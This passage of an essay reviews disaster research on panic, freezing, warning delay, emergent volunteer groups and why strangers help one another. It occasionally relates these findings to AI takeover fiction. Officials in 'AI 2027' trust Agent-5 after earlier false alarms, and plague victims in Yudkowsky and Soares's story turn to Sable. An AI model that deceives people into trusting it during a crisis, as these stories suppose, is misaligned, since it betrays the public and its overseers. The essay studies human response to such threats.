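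In *Gender, Social Norms, and Survival in Maritime Disasters* (2012), Mikael Elinder and Oscar Erixson examined records from 18 shipwrecks between 1852 and 2011, with more than 15,000 people on board. About 61 per cent of crew members survived, compared with 37 per cent of male passengers, 27 per cent of women and 15 per cent of children. Women had a clear survival advantage over men in only two of the wrecks, one of them the *Titanic*. Elinder and Erixson concluded that people on sinking ships mostly put their own survival first.

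They also found no link between how long a ship took to sink and how likely women were to survive compared with men, which counts against the economists' explanation of the *Lusitania*. The captain's orders mattered more. Women did better when he ordered women and children to go first, but few captains did. The best-known example of chivalry at sea therefore seems to have depended on officers willing to enforce it.

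It is harder to say how selfish the survivors were, because a passenger list records who lived, not what they did. Crew members know the ship, have practised with the boats and are often on deck already. Men of the period were more likely to be able to swim, and women wore heavier clothes. Some of the survival gap would therefore exist even if everyone had behaved well. But if men and crew had regularly given up their places, the figures should look very different, and the shipwreck records remain the strongest evidence that strangers do not reliably put the weak first when places run out. They are not evidence of panic, because people can take lifeboat seats from others calmly.

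### Do people freeze?

In the early 1950s, some researchers thought the typical disaster victim was stunned rather than fleeing or fighting. In *Individual Reactions to Community Disaster* (1951), the psychiatrist J. S. Tyhurst divided people's reactions into overlapping periods of impact, recoil and aftermath. He estimated that most victims are dazed and bewildered at first, with no conscious emotion. The anthropologist Anthony Wallace described a similar state in *Tornado in Worcester*, his study of a 1953 tornado in Massachusetts. This state became known as the "disaster syndrome". In the popular version, victims become docile and childlike and need looking after.

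Larger samples made the syndrome look much less common. In NORC's survey after the Arkansas tornado, only about 14 per cent of people showed anything like even its early stage. Sociologists came to see it as a brief reaction, lasting minutes or hours, that follows the most sudden disasters. Quarantelli listed helplessness among the myths. He wrote that survivors usually begin searching for others before the impact is fully over, and that official relief agencies are among the last places they turn to for help. The disagreement may partly arise because injured people are often very quiet, which a doctor who sees mainly the injured could easily mistake for a daze.

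The psychologist John Leach thinks freezing is common, though he is writing about a shorter period and a different kind of event. His main example in Leach (2011), *Survival psychology*, is the 1985 engine fire on a Boeing 737 at Manchester airport, which killed 55 people. Some passengers sat motionless in their seats until the smoke reached them. He also cites the official inquiry into the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform. The inquiry found that many men had apparently made no attempt to leave the accommodation block, and that more would have lived if they had.

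Leach had already offered an explanation in *Why people 'freeze' in an emergency* (2004), and he has since tested parts of it. He argues that threat reduces working memory, the small store in which people hold and handle information while they think. He gave parachutists a memory test shortly before a jump, after landing and on a day when they did not jump. Novices and experts both did markedly worse just before jumping, and the experts recovered faster. People in this state can still carry out routines that their surroundings trigger, but an unfamiliar action, such as opening a reserve parachute, requires deliberate recall, which fails. About 11 per cent of parachuting deaths involve a jumper who never opened the reserve.

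The experiments show that fear impairs thinking, but they don't show how often people freeze, and the parachutists in them did jump. Leach calls complete inaction "too common an occurrence to be ignored" but gives no figure. The cases are also hard to interpret afterwards. Piper Alpha's emergency procedure told the men to gather in the accommodation block and wait for helicopters, so some of those who stayed may have been following instructions. The cases do establish that some people sit still in danger when they could have moved. Quarantelli wrote mostly about the hours after a flood or tornado, and had little evidence either way about the first ninety seconds in a burning aircraft.

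### Waiting for confirmation

Researchers have much better evidence for ordinary delay. Auf der Heide describes a sequence that many studies report. People who hear a warning usually disbelieve it at first. If it seems credible, they check it with the radio, television, friends or neighbours, which researchers call "milling". If the sources disagree or the warning is vague, they tend to settle on the less frightening interpretation. The sociologist Thomas Drabek found in 2001 that most people told by officials to evacuate check with four or more sources before deciding.

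People can go on checking even when the danger is severe. In 1961 Hurricane Carla approached Texas with winds over 150 miles per hour, and newspapers reported more than 100,000 people fleeing in near panic. But between 70 and 80 per cent of the people on Galveston Island stayed, although most knew the storm would cut them off from the mainland. During the sarin gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995, one passenger heard an announcement about poison gas, walked upstairs a little faster than usual, tried to smoke a cigarette and started coughing. He realised he had breathed the gas and then took another train to work.

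False alarms make people slower to respond. In a nursing home fire, some residents ignored the first warnings because earlier alarms had been false, and they reacted only when others screamed. Some officials in *AI 2027* have more time to think but make the same mistake by trusting Agent-5 because earlier warnings about AI came to nothing.

Delay is often reasonable, because most alarms are false and a neighbour may know more. It becomes dangerous when the threat develops faster than people can check it, as it did in the Cabaret Room. Officials who hold back a warning for fear of causing panic can also leave people less time to escape.

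Auf der Heide notes an important exception for unfamiliar or invisible threats, such as chemical leaks or radiation. People sometimes respond to a vague warning about these threats as if the worst were about to happen, and some leave before anyone tells them to. An AI attack could also be unfamiliar and hard to see, so this exception may be more relevant to the AI stories than the evidence from hurricanes is.

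### Where the 80 per cent figure comes from

People often call this tendency "normalcy bias", the habit of treating an emergency as an ordinary situation. Popular accounts sometimes say that about 80 per cent of people show it in a disaster. The source cited for this is io9's *The frozen calm of normalcy bias*, a short 2013 article on a popular science site, but it gives a figure of about 70 per cent. The article lists three scholarly publications and *Time* magazine at the end, but doesn't link the number to any of them.

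The article also reports that 10 to 15 per cent of people "freak out" and another 10 to 15 per cent act appropriately. This resembles the psychiatrist Tyhurst's older account, in which most people are stunned and smaller numbers are either composed or distraught. If the article's figure for people who carry on as normal did come from Tyhurst, it was originally his rough estimate of how many people are dazed.

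The article covers behavior too varied for a single percentage to describe. Its examples include airline passengers who sit and watch flames approach, people who delay others on their way to a storm shelter, and people who ask around before acting. A combined total would include World Trade Center survivors who spoke to someone before leaving, even if the conversation lasted ten seconds and persuaded them to go.

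### How much depends on the definition

Aguirre thinks evacuation studies have largely refuted the idea that people drop their ordinary ties when they flee, because the studies keep finding people who are deeply concerned about others. A sceptic could object that if shouting someone's name or holding their hand is enough to show that a person's ties are intact, hardly anyone will count as panicking, however wildly they run.

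Auf der Heide's definition is stricter still and counts only flight that is also irrational, groundless or hysterical. By that definition, a patron who leapt over tables at the supper club was not panicking, because the fire was real and the door was locked. The conditions that are supposed to produce irrational flight are also the ones in which running makes most sense. One of them is a belief that flight is the only way to survive, and anyone who correctly believes that has a good reason to run.

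Loose use of the word "panic" causes the opposite error, overcounting. A fire official at the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing reported "absolute unrestrained panic" in the building. His evidence was that people were trying to get in, and the building had so many entrances that he could hardly keep them out.

Feinberg and Johnson also point out that writers on "mass panic" seldom make clear whether they mean many individuals panicking or something the crowd does as a whole. The bombing Smith studied shows how this can matter. He counted panic in 20 of the 80 people in the room (25 per cent) and in 6 of the 21 families and groups of friends (29 per cent). A researcher who asked only whether the whole room had panicked would have answered no and recorded the bombing as another disaster without mass panic.

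## How do people organise themselves when official help is missing?

After an earthquake or flood, professional rescuers may be hours or days away because roads are blocked or there are more collapsed buildings than teams. Survivors usually start searching without them. *Some Legal and Criminal Implications of Research Findings* (Quarantelli, 1988) describes how survivors work out who in the neighbourhood is missing, find the injured and often get them to medical treatment. Emergency staff sometimes mistake this for confusion because it doesn't follow their instructions.

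### Four kinds of organisation

The Disaster Research Center sorts organisations that respond to a disaster into four types, according to whether they have their usual structure and whether they are doing their usual work.

| | Usual tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing structure** | Established: a fire department fighting fires | Extending: a construction company clearing debris from the streets |
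| **New structure** | Expanding: a Red Cross chapter that takes in many volunteers | Emergent: a search and rescue team that neighbours form on the spot |

A Red Cross chapter still does relief work, but it has planned to grow into a much larger organisation. A construction company keeps its foremen and crews but gives them a different job. In an emergent group, both the relationships and the work are new.

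Quarantelli thought that established organisations could handle an everyday emergency alone, that the other three types become more important as the event gets worse, and that a catastrophe requires all four. Emergent groups therefore matter most in catastrophes, which researchers have studied less than smaller events.

New groups do not always form in a disaster. Parr (1969) compared three community emergencies in which they formed with two in which none did, and looked for an explanation in people's state of mind, their culture and the structure of the community. Twigg and Mosel (2017), in *Emergent groups and spontaneous volunteers in urban disaster response*, reviewed 120 documents and concluded that groups are most likely to form when people think that official agencies cannot cope and that citizens should step in. The belief that citizens should act varies between countries. Before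 1995, for example, Japanese disaster planning left nearly everything to government agencies, and the public took little part in it.

### One group from start to finish

Emergent groups are hard to study because they often dissolve before a researcher hears of them. In October 1970 Thomas Forrest, a sociologist with the Disaster Research Center, went to southern California after brush fires had burned 525,000 acres, destroyed or damaged about 1,500 buildings and killed 13 people. He asked officials which needs nobody was meeting and followed up their suggestions, many of which led nowhere. He found five new groups and interviewed at least four members of each. *Structural Differentiation in Emergent Groups* (Forrest, 1974) follows one of them, the San Diego Support Group, from its first afternoon to its last day.

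On Sunday 27 September, people living east of San Diego received orders to leave their homes and register at the county's civil defence headquarters. The staff were too busy coordinating other agencies to register anyone, so they asked the public for help.

The volunteers were people who happened to hear about it. A woman Forrest calls Mrs. B., the vice president of a local women's club, heard from a friend and brought her husband. Other volunteers were already setting up tables and card files. By late afternoon evacuees had filled the corridors, and Mr. B. jumped onto a table and asked everyone to line up. After that, people went to him for decisions.

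The volunteers divided up the work that evening, when the flow of evacuees stopped. Mr. B. called a friend, an insurance salesman with flexible hours, and the two agreed to split the days and nights. They assigned volunteers who seemed dependable to run a supply room and a first-aid area, find homes for evacuees, and take coffee and sandwiches to the firefighters.

They also improvised their communications. Callers kept offering food, shelter and places to keep horses, and volunteers wrote each offer on a card with the caller's name, address and phone number. They soon needed four more telephone lines.

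On Monday, tired firefighters began arriving instead of evacuees, so the group reorganised to provide beds and meals. Volunteers from women's clubs washed the firefighters' clothes at laundromats while the men slept. By Wednesday the group had five departments, with fifteen people on duty at all times.

The group worked in a government building but chose its own leaders and made its own decisions. Groups elsewhere had to work harder for official recognition. In Harbison Canyon, an isolated community of a few hundred families, a woman turned the thrift shop she ran into a relief centre. Civil defence and the Red Cross wanted an "official" person who could confirm that the centre's requests were genuine, so she took on that role and signed for supplies.

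The San Diego group closed a week after it started. By then the fire was under control and residents had gone home. The volunteers gave the remaining supplies to organisations still helping fire victims.

The groups Forrest studied were new, but many of their members already knew each other. Their leaders included the presidents of women's clubs, the president of a parent-teacher association and a member of a township council, and they tended to recruit people they had worked with before. The groups also had clear leaders, and the coordinator in Malibu accepted the post only on condition that he could more or less "rule by edict". Twigg and Mosel, by contrast, describe emergent groups as usually having little or no leadership structure. The difference may be because Forrest found groups through officials, who are more likely to know of groups with a leader.

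### The boats of 11 September

The evacuation of lower Manhattan by water shows the same process on a much larger scale. After the attack on the World Trade Center, the subway and trains stopped running and the authorities closed the bridges and tunnels. People who ran south from the towers reached the harbour and could go no further.

On 11 September 2001, boats took about half a million people off Manhattan in nine hours. The Dunkirk evacuation of 1940 took nine days to rescue some 340,000 soldiers. The University of Delaware's *On 9/11, America's Dunkirk* (2016) summarises the findings of the sociologist Tricia Wachtendorf and the disaster researcher James Kendra, who arrived in New York two days after the attacks, spent two months interviewing people and returned about a year later.

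A lieutenant told the U.S. Coast Guard's oral history programme that, before 11 September 2001, there had been no plan for evacuating lower Manhattan by water if the bridges and tunnels closed. That day, Staten Island ferries that had dropped off commuters minutes earlier turned round and came back for them. Imperatore, of the ferry company NY Waterway, recalled in Professional Mariner's *A shining light in our darkest hour* that no central authority was coordinating anything yet, "so we just went ahead and did it."

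Tugboats, tour boats, fishing boats and private party boats joined them. Word spread informally at first, and then the Coast Guard broadcast a call for help. Crews spray-painted "Hoboken" and other destinations on signs so people knew where they would land. Most boats made several trips and brought firefighters, paramedics and supplies on the way back. Some smaller boats carried medical staff upriver to be near a hospital that expected many of the injured. A fireboat that the city had retired as obsolete went back to work.

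In the Disaster Research Center's typology, a ferry crew carrying passengers was doing close to its usual job, while a tugboat crew carrying them was an extending organisation, because this was not its usual work. The emergent part was the arrangement between the boat crews, the people on the quays and the Coast Guard, which nobody had set up beforehand and no single person ran.

All the numbers are rough. *Community Behavior and Response to Disaster* (Powers and Daily, 2010) gives a range of 300,000 to 1,000,000 people. Smithsonian Magazine also reports half a million but counts about 150 commercial vessels, while the university refers to hundreds of boat operators. With 150 vessels, the average would be about 3,300 people each, so the large ferries must have carried many of the passengers. Even the lowest estimate is a large number of people to move without a plan.

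Kendra and Wachtendorf think the boat evacuation worked because the crews knew each other, the harbour and their vessels very well. They had practised almost every part of the job, though never for this purpose. The evacuees feared another attack, but none came, and nobody tried to stop the boats.

### Ordinary conversation on the radio

Radio recordings avoid a weakness of interviews, which can make a response sound more orderly than it was. Renshaw, Livas and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Complex Interactions in a Disrupted Environment*, analysed transcripts of radio traffic among 17 groups of responders on the morning of the attack. Each group used one channel and had between 24 and 256 members. Nine were specialists such as police and security staff, and the other eight included maintenance workers and electricians. The transcripts begin just after the first plane hit and run for up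 to three hours and 33 minutes, though some stop earlier because the building collapsed.

To find out what determined who called whom, the team fitted a statistical model to each group that estimated, after every call, who was likely to speak next and to whom. Possible explanations included habits of conversation (if A calls B, B answers A), people's formal jobs, and a tendency to call whoever had already been talking a lot.

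Turn-taking was the only factor common to the models for all 17 groups. On average, a model's top prediction correctly identified both the next speaker and the person addressed 58 per cent of the time, while a random guess would almost never do so. The team found no systematic difference between specialists and the others. Everyone relied on much the same habits, which are part of radio procedure but also resemble how people take turns in any conversation.

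Those habits also helped to produce coordinators. In every group a few people handled a large share of the traffic. Dispatchers and managers were more likely than others to become these hubs, but an earlier analysis of the same transcripts had found that most hubs held no coordinating post. To see why hubs formed, Renshaw and colleagues simulated the radio traffic with one factor removed at a time. Removing the conversational habits reduced the concentration of traffic by 72 per cent on average, compared with 37 per cent for the effect of formal jobs and 30 per cent for the tendency to call busy speakers. Someone who answers a call probably gets drawn into the next exchange and the one after it, until others start to rely on that person. In two police groups, however, formal jobs mattered more.

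The transcripts show that people kept talking in an orderly way, but not whether they made good decisions. The team also left out calls addressed generally, such as to "anyone" or "all units", which may have included some of the most desperate calls. Several of the groups were across the river in New Jersey. All of the groups used a single voice channel, where people have to take turns to be heard, so coordination might look different in a group chat.

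### Who digs people out

Local help is most urgent after an earthquake, because people trapped in rubble become much less likely to survive as the hours pass. Most of those who survive get out within 24 hours, often before specialist teams arrive. People near a collapsed building start digging within minutes. Those who know the victims or the neighbourhood join them over the next few hours, and trained teams later take on more of the work.

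Twigg and Mosel collected estimates of how many people local rescuers saved. By various estimates, local people rescued 60 to 90 per cent of those trapped by the 1995 earthquake in Kobe, Japan, before the emergency services arrived. A study of seven settlements hit by the 1980 earthquake in southern Italy found that untrained survivors from the same village had saved 90 per cent of the people rescued from collapsed buildings. A claim that survivors of the 1976 earthquake in Tangshan, China, rescued some 300,000 people, about half of those trapped, has never been verified.

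Neighbours get there first and free the people who are easiest to reach, while specialist teams are left with the difficult cases. These shares therefore do not mean that neighbours are better rescuers than professionals. The figures still show that a city that relied only on its emergency services would lose many people it could have saved.

An estimated 10 per cent of Mexico City's population, about 2 million people, did some kind of voluntary work in the response to the 1985 earthquake. This is the best-known figure from that disaster, but it doesn't measure what share of the survivors the volunteers rescued. Help from neighbours can fall well short of what people need. After the 1999 Marmara earthquake in Turkey, 34 per cent of the victims in one survey said that most of their early help had come from family, neighbours and their own efforts. Only 10.3 per cent mentioned the state, so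 a majority named neither.

### When too many people come

Disaster researchers use the word "convergence" for the movement of people, supplies and messages toward a disaster, most of it uninvited. Between 30,000 and 40,000 volunteers without any official role went to the World Trade Center site after the attack, and the American Red Cross received 22,000 offers of help in two and a half weeks. Estimates for the Kobe earthquake run from 630,000 to 1.4 million volunteers over several months. Many were students, who were on a break in the academic year when the earthquake struck.

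Floods on 29 October 2024 killed more than 200 people in the Spanish province of Valencia. A diverted river channel protected the centre of the city of Valencia, while towns to the south filled with mud. Within days, thousands of people from the city walked across a footbridge to those towns with brooms, shovels and bottled water. The regional government asked them to go home because they were blocking roads that emergency vehicles needed. It then tried to organise them, using buses from a meeting point in the city, and thousands turned up.

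Officials have complained about unofficial volunteers for decades, often with good reason. After the 2008 earthquake in Wenchuan, China, an official said that anyone with a van was trying to deliver supplies, and that troops ended up looking after the volunteers when they should have been doing relief work. Volunteers often bring no food, shelter or protective clothing, and so use up supplies that victims need. They also duplicate each other's work. In Kobe, the Nishinomiya Volunteer Network solved this by coordinating the new groups and sharing out tasks with the government.

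Untrained rescuers can also hurt people, including themselves. After the 1995 earthquake on the Russian island of Sakhalin, volunteers made it harder to get some victims out of the rubble. In Mexico City, the local Red Cross sent an official to the disaster zone to stop its young volunteers, most of them teenagers, from attempting rescues that were too dangerous. Twigg and Mosel warn that such volunteers risk death, but give no estimate of how many have died.

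The people already on the scene have to decide whom to let in. Kendra and Wachtendorf (2003), in *Reconsidering Convergence and Converger Legitimacy*, found that access to the World Trade Center site depended on whether others saw a person as having a legitimate reason to be there. Agencies in a crisis rarely have time to confirm that someone who claims to be a doctor or an engineer is one. Boat captains had an advantage because others could see their boats and didn't have to rely only on their word.

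Some groups also leave people out. The close ties that help neighbours act quickly can direct aid to those who already have connections. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, well-connected groups in Port-au-Prince obtained shelter materials through aid agencies while poorer people without such contacts got nothing. In Tamil Nadu, India, strong local networks sped up recovery from the 2004 tsunami for some people but made it harder for women, migrants, Muslims and Dalits (people at the bottom of the Hindu caste system). After the 2010 earthquake in Concepción, Chile, residents who feared looters organised to close off their streets to outsiders.

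### How long the groups last

Some emergent groups last a few hours, and most probably disappear when the crisis is over. Members come and go, and those who leave take what they have learned with them. In California, how long the groups expected to last depended on the need. The organisers of a relief centre in the town of Crest thought it would be needed for about a month. Two groups in Malibu planned to continue until January, because winter rain on the burned hillsides could cause mudslides.

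A few volunteer efforts have lasting effects. The volunteers in Kobe inspired a national network that was still active after Japan's 2011 earthquake and tsunami, and the government changed its disaster laws to recognise volunteers. In Australia, 22,000 people registered with emergency organisations after the 2009 bushfires. But registering is easier than volunteering year after year, and Twigg and Mosel note that keeping volunteers motivated takes effort.

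### What the groups depended on

Nearly all the groups in these cases included people who were there and could see what needed doing without an expert to explain it. They saw evacuees filling a corridor, or a crowd standing at the water's edge. In the AI stories, the evidence that something is wrong is often inside a company's computers, where a neighbour or a passing boat captain would never see it.

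Local knowledge also mattered. Neighbours know who is likely to be at home and where in the building they sleep. Forrest's organisers knew which of their friends were reliable, and the ferry crews knew the harbour. Outsiders may bring better skills, but they have to learn these things from busy locals.

The groups also needed equipment that still worked. Miners and oil workers on Sakhalin brought their own machinery to the collapsed buildings, and volunteers in San Diego had trucks, laundromats and a kitchen. They needed a way to communicate too, though it could be as simple as a shared radio channel or a painted sign. These cases do not show how people would cope if vehicles, telephones and payment systems all failed at once over a wide area, or if people could not trust the messages they received.

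Officials sometimes helped citizens who organised themselves and sometimes got in their way. After a gasoline explosion in Guadalajara, Mexico, in 1992, agencies lent equipment to citizens and organised them into teams. The Turkish government was slow to respond to the Marmara earthquake, then moved firmly to control the independent groups that had been doing the relief work.

Twigg and Mosel found very little research on emergent groups in cities during conflicts or long crises, when people may need help for months and may have good reason to fear some of those who offer it.

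## Why do strangers help one another under threat?

Many of the people who organise after a disaster already know each other, as Forrest's volunteers in California did. It is harder to explain why passengers on a sinking ship or a bombed train help people they have never met, when stopping to help may get them killed. Researchers have offered four main explanations. One person can have all four motives at once, but the explanations differ on whom people will help and when they will stop helping.

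### Familiar people and familiar roles

The simplest explanation is that people keep behaving much as they did before the danger. Norris Johnson, who studied the Beverly Hills fire and the crush outside the Who concert, argued that everyday roles and rules of conduct stay in force and shape who helps whom. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* (Drury, Carter and colleagues, 2019) cites two examples from his cases. In the crush, men tried to help women more often than women tried to help men. In the fire, elderly and infirm people got more help than the able-bodied.

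In Mawson's version, which is based on attachment, frightened people move towards the people and things they know, and having familiar people nearby calms them. This accounts well for the couples in the Station nightclub who headed for each other through the smoke. As Drury, Cocking and Reicher (2009) point out in *Everyone for themselves?*, it also implies that people among strangers in an unfamiliar place would panic.

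Johnson could reply that strangers help because helping someone in trouble is also an everyday rule. But some everyday rules conflict, as this one can with minding your own business on a train. Unless a theory specifies which rule people will follow, it can describe what they did but can't predict it.

### Rules that a crowd makes for itself

The sociologists Ralph Turner and Lewis Killian thought that an emergency often leaves people without a rule that fits. People look around, talk and try out suggestions until most of them accept one view of what is happening and what a decent person should do. After that, even people with private doubts feel pressure to go along.

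The "milling" that delays evacuations would be part of this process, as would Mr. B.'s success in getting the San Diego evacuees to line up. Help should therefore depend heavily on what people see and hear others doing. A crowd could also settle on a bad rule, such as staying put or leaving slower people behind, and the theory cannot predict which rule a crowd will adopt.

### Suspended divisions

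Charles Fritz, a sociologist on the NORC team, made the broadest claim. He argued, partly from studies of wartime bombing, that disasters suspend everyday social divisions. In his account, survivors can see that danger and loss strike people of every rank, so they become a "community of sufferers" in which old distinctions matter less.

Help should then cross lines of class, religion and neighbourhood, and it should fade as ordinary life returns. The evidence is mixed, even where people helped generously. In Port-au-Prince and Tamil Nadu, old divisions survived the disaster and affected who benefited from local ties.

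### Shared identity

The psychologists John Drury, Chris Cocking and Stephen Reicher also start from common danger, but describe a more specific mechanism. They draw on self-categorisation theory, which holds that people sometimes think of themselves as individuals and sometimes as group members, depending on the situation. Someone thinking as a group member treats other members' interests as her own, even if she does not know or like them. Strangers have a shared identity when they see themselves as one group, usually because they face the same danger.

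The idea came partly from research on clashes between crowds and police. A crowd may begin as many small groups that happen to be in the same place. If the police treat all of them as troublemakers, they start to see themselves as one group and to support each other. In a disaster, the fire or the rising water has the same effect. The University of Sussex's *Letter from Santiago* (2015) says, "People give support to others because the 'others' are now 'us'."

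In this theory, people draw a new boundary around those in danger, and someone outside it may get less help, whereas Fritz thought that boundaries between groups dissolve. If shared danger unites people, those who feel it most should be the most helpful. The old prediction about panic was that greater danger should produce more pushing, because frightened people simply compete to survive.

| Explanation | Whom people help | When help should weaken |
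|---|---|---|
| Familiar people and roles | Companions, and those whom ordinary manners favour | Among strangers in an unfamiliar place |
| New rules | Whoever the crowd comes to think it should help | When people cannot see or talk to one another |
| Suspended divisions | Anyone in the stricken community | When losses are visibly unequal, or ordinary life returns |
| Shared identity | Anyone facing the same danger | When people feel alone in the danger, or see others as rivals |

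### Survivors of eleven emergencies

To test the identity explanation, Drury, Cocking and Reicher advertised in British national newspapers and interviewed 21 people who had been in 11 emergencies between 1971 and 2003. Four had been in the 1989 crush at Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield, and four on the cruise ship *Jupiter*, which sank in 1988 with 400 British school pupils aboard. Others had escaped fires in a hotel or a stadium. Some had evacuated office towers in London or Frankfurt, where people wrongly feared an attack by plane. The study also covered a free beach concert in Brighton, where 250,000 people came instead of the expected 60,000 and many feared a crush.

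The interviews lasted between 45 and 90 minutes. Interviewers asked what people had done and who had helped whom before asking whether there had been any sense of unity. From the transcripts, the researchers judged that twelve people had clearly felt united with strangers around them, and that nine had not or had been ambiguous. A second coder, working separately on a sample, agreed with the lead researcher on 152 of 189 judgements.

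Eleven of the 12 who had felt united said that others had shared the sense of danger, compared with six of the other nine. Eight of the 12 said they had helped someone, compared with three of the nine. The 12 recalled seeing 34 people help others, an average of 2.8 each, and the nine recalled 14, an average of 1.6. Most of this help went to strangers, which counts against the strict form of Mawson's theory.

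People also still followed Johnson's everyday rules. Two thirds of those who had felt united described others following them, compared with only a third of the rest. Drury and his co-authors take this to mean that people are most likely to keep their ordinary manners when they feel they belong together. But the influence might equally run the other way, with an orderly crowd making people feel that they belong together.

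Some of the most useful evidence comes from people whose sense of belonging to the crowd changed during the event. Seven of those at the football matches and the beach concert had felt part of the crowd before anything went wrong, and six of them said that the feeling grew or came to include more people. A man at Hillsborough recalled that fans of both sides "stopped being supporters of a football team and were just people." The exception was a woman at the concert who saw no danger from the tide. As people barged past her, she began to feel that everyone except her five or six friends was "the enemy".

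The numbers are too small to settle much, so the paper reports no statistical tests. If feeling united had no bearing on helping, at least eight of the 11 helpers would still be among the 12 by chance about one time in seven. The paper's breakdown by sex implies that six of the 12 and two of the nine helped, so even the raw counts are uncertain by a person or two.

About half the interviewees also said there had been "mass panic", though they all went on to describe people helping. Drury and colleagues suggest that these interviewees had picked up a stock phrase from films and news reports and were using it to mean fear. This is plausible, but wartime camaraderie is a cliché too. A *Jupiter* survivor compared the mood to the camaraderie "you hear about in the war times", and a man at Hillsborough mentioned the "old English spirit". Interviewees may therefore also have been repeating a cliché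 when they described the crowd as united.

### The London bombings

On 7 July 2005, terrorists bombed three Underground trains and a bus in London. The same three psychologists were due to present their research on emergency evacuations at a Royal Society exhibition that day. Staff ordered Drury and other grumbling commuters off the trains before anyone knew why, according to *20 years since the London bombings* (2025), a post on his research blog.

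In *The Nature of Collective Resilience*, Drury, Cocking and Reicher analysed accounts from more than 90 survivors and 56 witnesses, looking for signs of selfishness and mass panic as well as help and unity. Selfish behaviour was rare and mutual help was more common. After the explosions, survivors had believed they might still die, and this made at least some of them feel united with the people around them. The accounts also linked this unity to helping.

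The bombings are a better test than the 11 emergencies in one respect, because many people described the same morning. Rush-hour passengers also tend to travel alone, so companionship can't explain much of the help. Mawson's supporters could fairly object that trains are familiar places to commuters. The passengers were not competing for lifeboat seats, so their behaviour does not contradict the shipwreck records.

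*Survivors' Solidarity and Attachment in the Immediate Aftermath of the Typhoon Haiyan* (Bartolucci and Magni, 2017) builds on Mawson's theory. It examines whether 288 people affected by the 2013 typhoon in the Philippines had familiar people nearby and how much physical danger they perceived. It too found a great deal of help for strangers. People may well look for their families first and still help whoever is next to them, so attachment may explain where people go better than whom they help.

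### The Chile earthquake

The largest of the three tests followed the magnitude 8.8 earthquake and tsunami that struck Chile in February 2010 and killed more than 500 people. Drury, Brown and colleagues surveyed 1,240 affected adults for *Emergent social identity and observing social support predict social support* (2016) and examined which answers predicted others.

In the results, people who had been more exposed to the disaster felt more strongly that they shared a fate with other victims. Those who felt this identified more with the other victims, and those who identified more gave more emotional support. The sense of common fate was linked to helping only through identification.

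Expectations mattered more for coordinated practical work. People who identified with other victims were more likely to expect support from them, and those who expected support were more likely to join in. This is the best evidence that people help partly because they trust others to do the same.

Seeing other people help also predicted both kinds of helping, as Turner and Killian would expect. The strength of this link depended on how much a person identified with the other victims. The survey therefore supports two of the explanations and gives no reason to choose only one.

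*Responding to Natural Disasters* (Maki, Dwyer and colleagues, 2019) compares surveys from before and after Chile's 2010 earthquake, which is rare in disaster research. Interviewers questioned 644 people in Santiago in mid-2009 and a new sample of 1,389 people in six cities in September and October 2010. The second sample identified slightly more strongly with Chile, by 0.28 of a standard deviation, but valued helping and sharing about as much as the first. Its members gave more money to disaster relief but less to beggars, charities and national collections, so the earthquake may have redirected some of their generosity instead of increasing it.

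Comparing the two samples still doesn't isolate the effect of the earthquake. The second round of interviews coincided with Chile's bicentenary and with the wait to rescue 33 trapped miners, and either could have raised national feeling. Within the second sample, people who identified strongly with Chile gave more money and goods but were no more likely to help with reconstruction, while people who valued helping others were more likely to do so. This is also only an indirect test of Drury's theory, because feeling Chilean is different from feeling at one with fellow survivors.

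People near the epicentre felt most Chilean and were most likely to help rebuild. Looting also occurred in the same region, where looters raided 57 supermarkets, pharmacies, banks and other large premises in the Concepción metropolitan area, according to Dussaillant and Guzmán.

Shared identity may matter most in getting people to help when a disaster affects them only indirectly. *Collective resilience in the disaster recovery period*, a survey of residents after flooding, compared three groups. Flooded residents who saw others helping tended to help as well, whether or not they identified with the community, perhaps because they didn't need a sense of belonging to see what had to be done. Among indirectly affected residents, this was true only of those who identified strongly with the community. Among unaffected residents, seeing help and giving it were unrelated.

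### What the studies cannot show

All of these studies find that unity and helping go together, but none shows which comes first. People may feel united with strangers because a stranger has just pulled them out of a crush. The Chile survey has the same problem despite its size, because people answered all the questions at about the same time. Its order, from danger to identity to help, comes from the theory, and a partly reversed order might fit the answers just as well.

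A third factor may also cause both the feeling of unity and the helping. A person in the worst part of a crush sees more danger and more people who need lifting, so she has more reason to feel united with others and more chances to help, even if neither affects the other.

The study also has the usual weaknesses of interviews. The survivor of the 1971 hotel fire described it to the researchers some three decades later. People who had behaved badly may not have answered a newspaper advertisement. Drury, Cocking and Reicher concede that interviews are better evidence of what survivors felt, and wanted to say, than of what happened.

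Experimenters can change people's sense of identity and observe the effects, but only without real danger. Maki and colleagues describe a study in which Levine and Thompson led some British students to think of themselves as British and others as European, then told them about imaginary disasters. Those thinking of themselves as European were more willing to help after a disaster in Europe, but no more willing after one in South America. In Kugihara's laboratory simulation of emergency escapes, groups cooperated or behaved aggressively according to the norms of their identity. Belonging to a group seems to increase helping when the group expects its members to help.

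The identity explanation has also become harder to test as its supporters have extended it. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* argues that shared identity can largely account for the other three explanations, since family ties, norms and communities of sufferers all involve seeing others as "us". This may be true, but if every act of help between relatives, colleagues or strangers supports the theory, it is hard to say what kind of help would be evidence against it. The theory is most informative when its predictions differ from the others'. It predicts that strangers who perceive a shared danger will help each other more than strangers in the same place who do not.

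### What cooperation needs

Although the explanations disagree about motives, they agree fairly well on what people must see, know or expect before strangers cooperate on any scale:

1. People see the same danger. Fritz's community of sufferers and Drury's shared identity both begin here.
2. They know that they face it together. Private fear, however strong, gives nobody a reason to think of others as "us".
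3. They can recognise one another. Families have to find their members, crowds have to see what others are doing, and helpers have to know who is in the same position as they are.
4. They expect help to be returned, by somebody if not by the person they helped.

The evidence is strongest for the first two conditions, which the interviews, the London accounts and the Chile survey all support. The evidence for the fourth comes mainly from the Chile survey. Nobody tested the third directly, but the others would be of little use without it.

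None of the four conditions is strictly necessary. Three of the nine interviewees who felt no clear unity still helped someone, and flooded residents helped whether or not they identified with their neighbours. The conditions also don't protect people from trusting the wrong helper. The plague in Yudkowsky and Soares's story easily meets the first two, and people still turn to Sable for help.

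## When does solidarity fail or turn violent?

Neighbours who dig through rubble and tugboat crews who take on passengers can get close to the people they help without endangering them. They can also see what has happened, and nobody disputes it. People have helped one another less reliably in events without these features, such as epidemics and oil spills. After an earthquake in Japan in 1923, people readily worked together to kill their neighbours.

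### When helping can kill the helper

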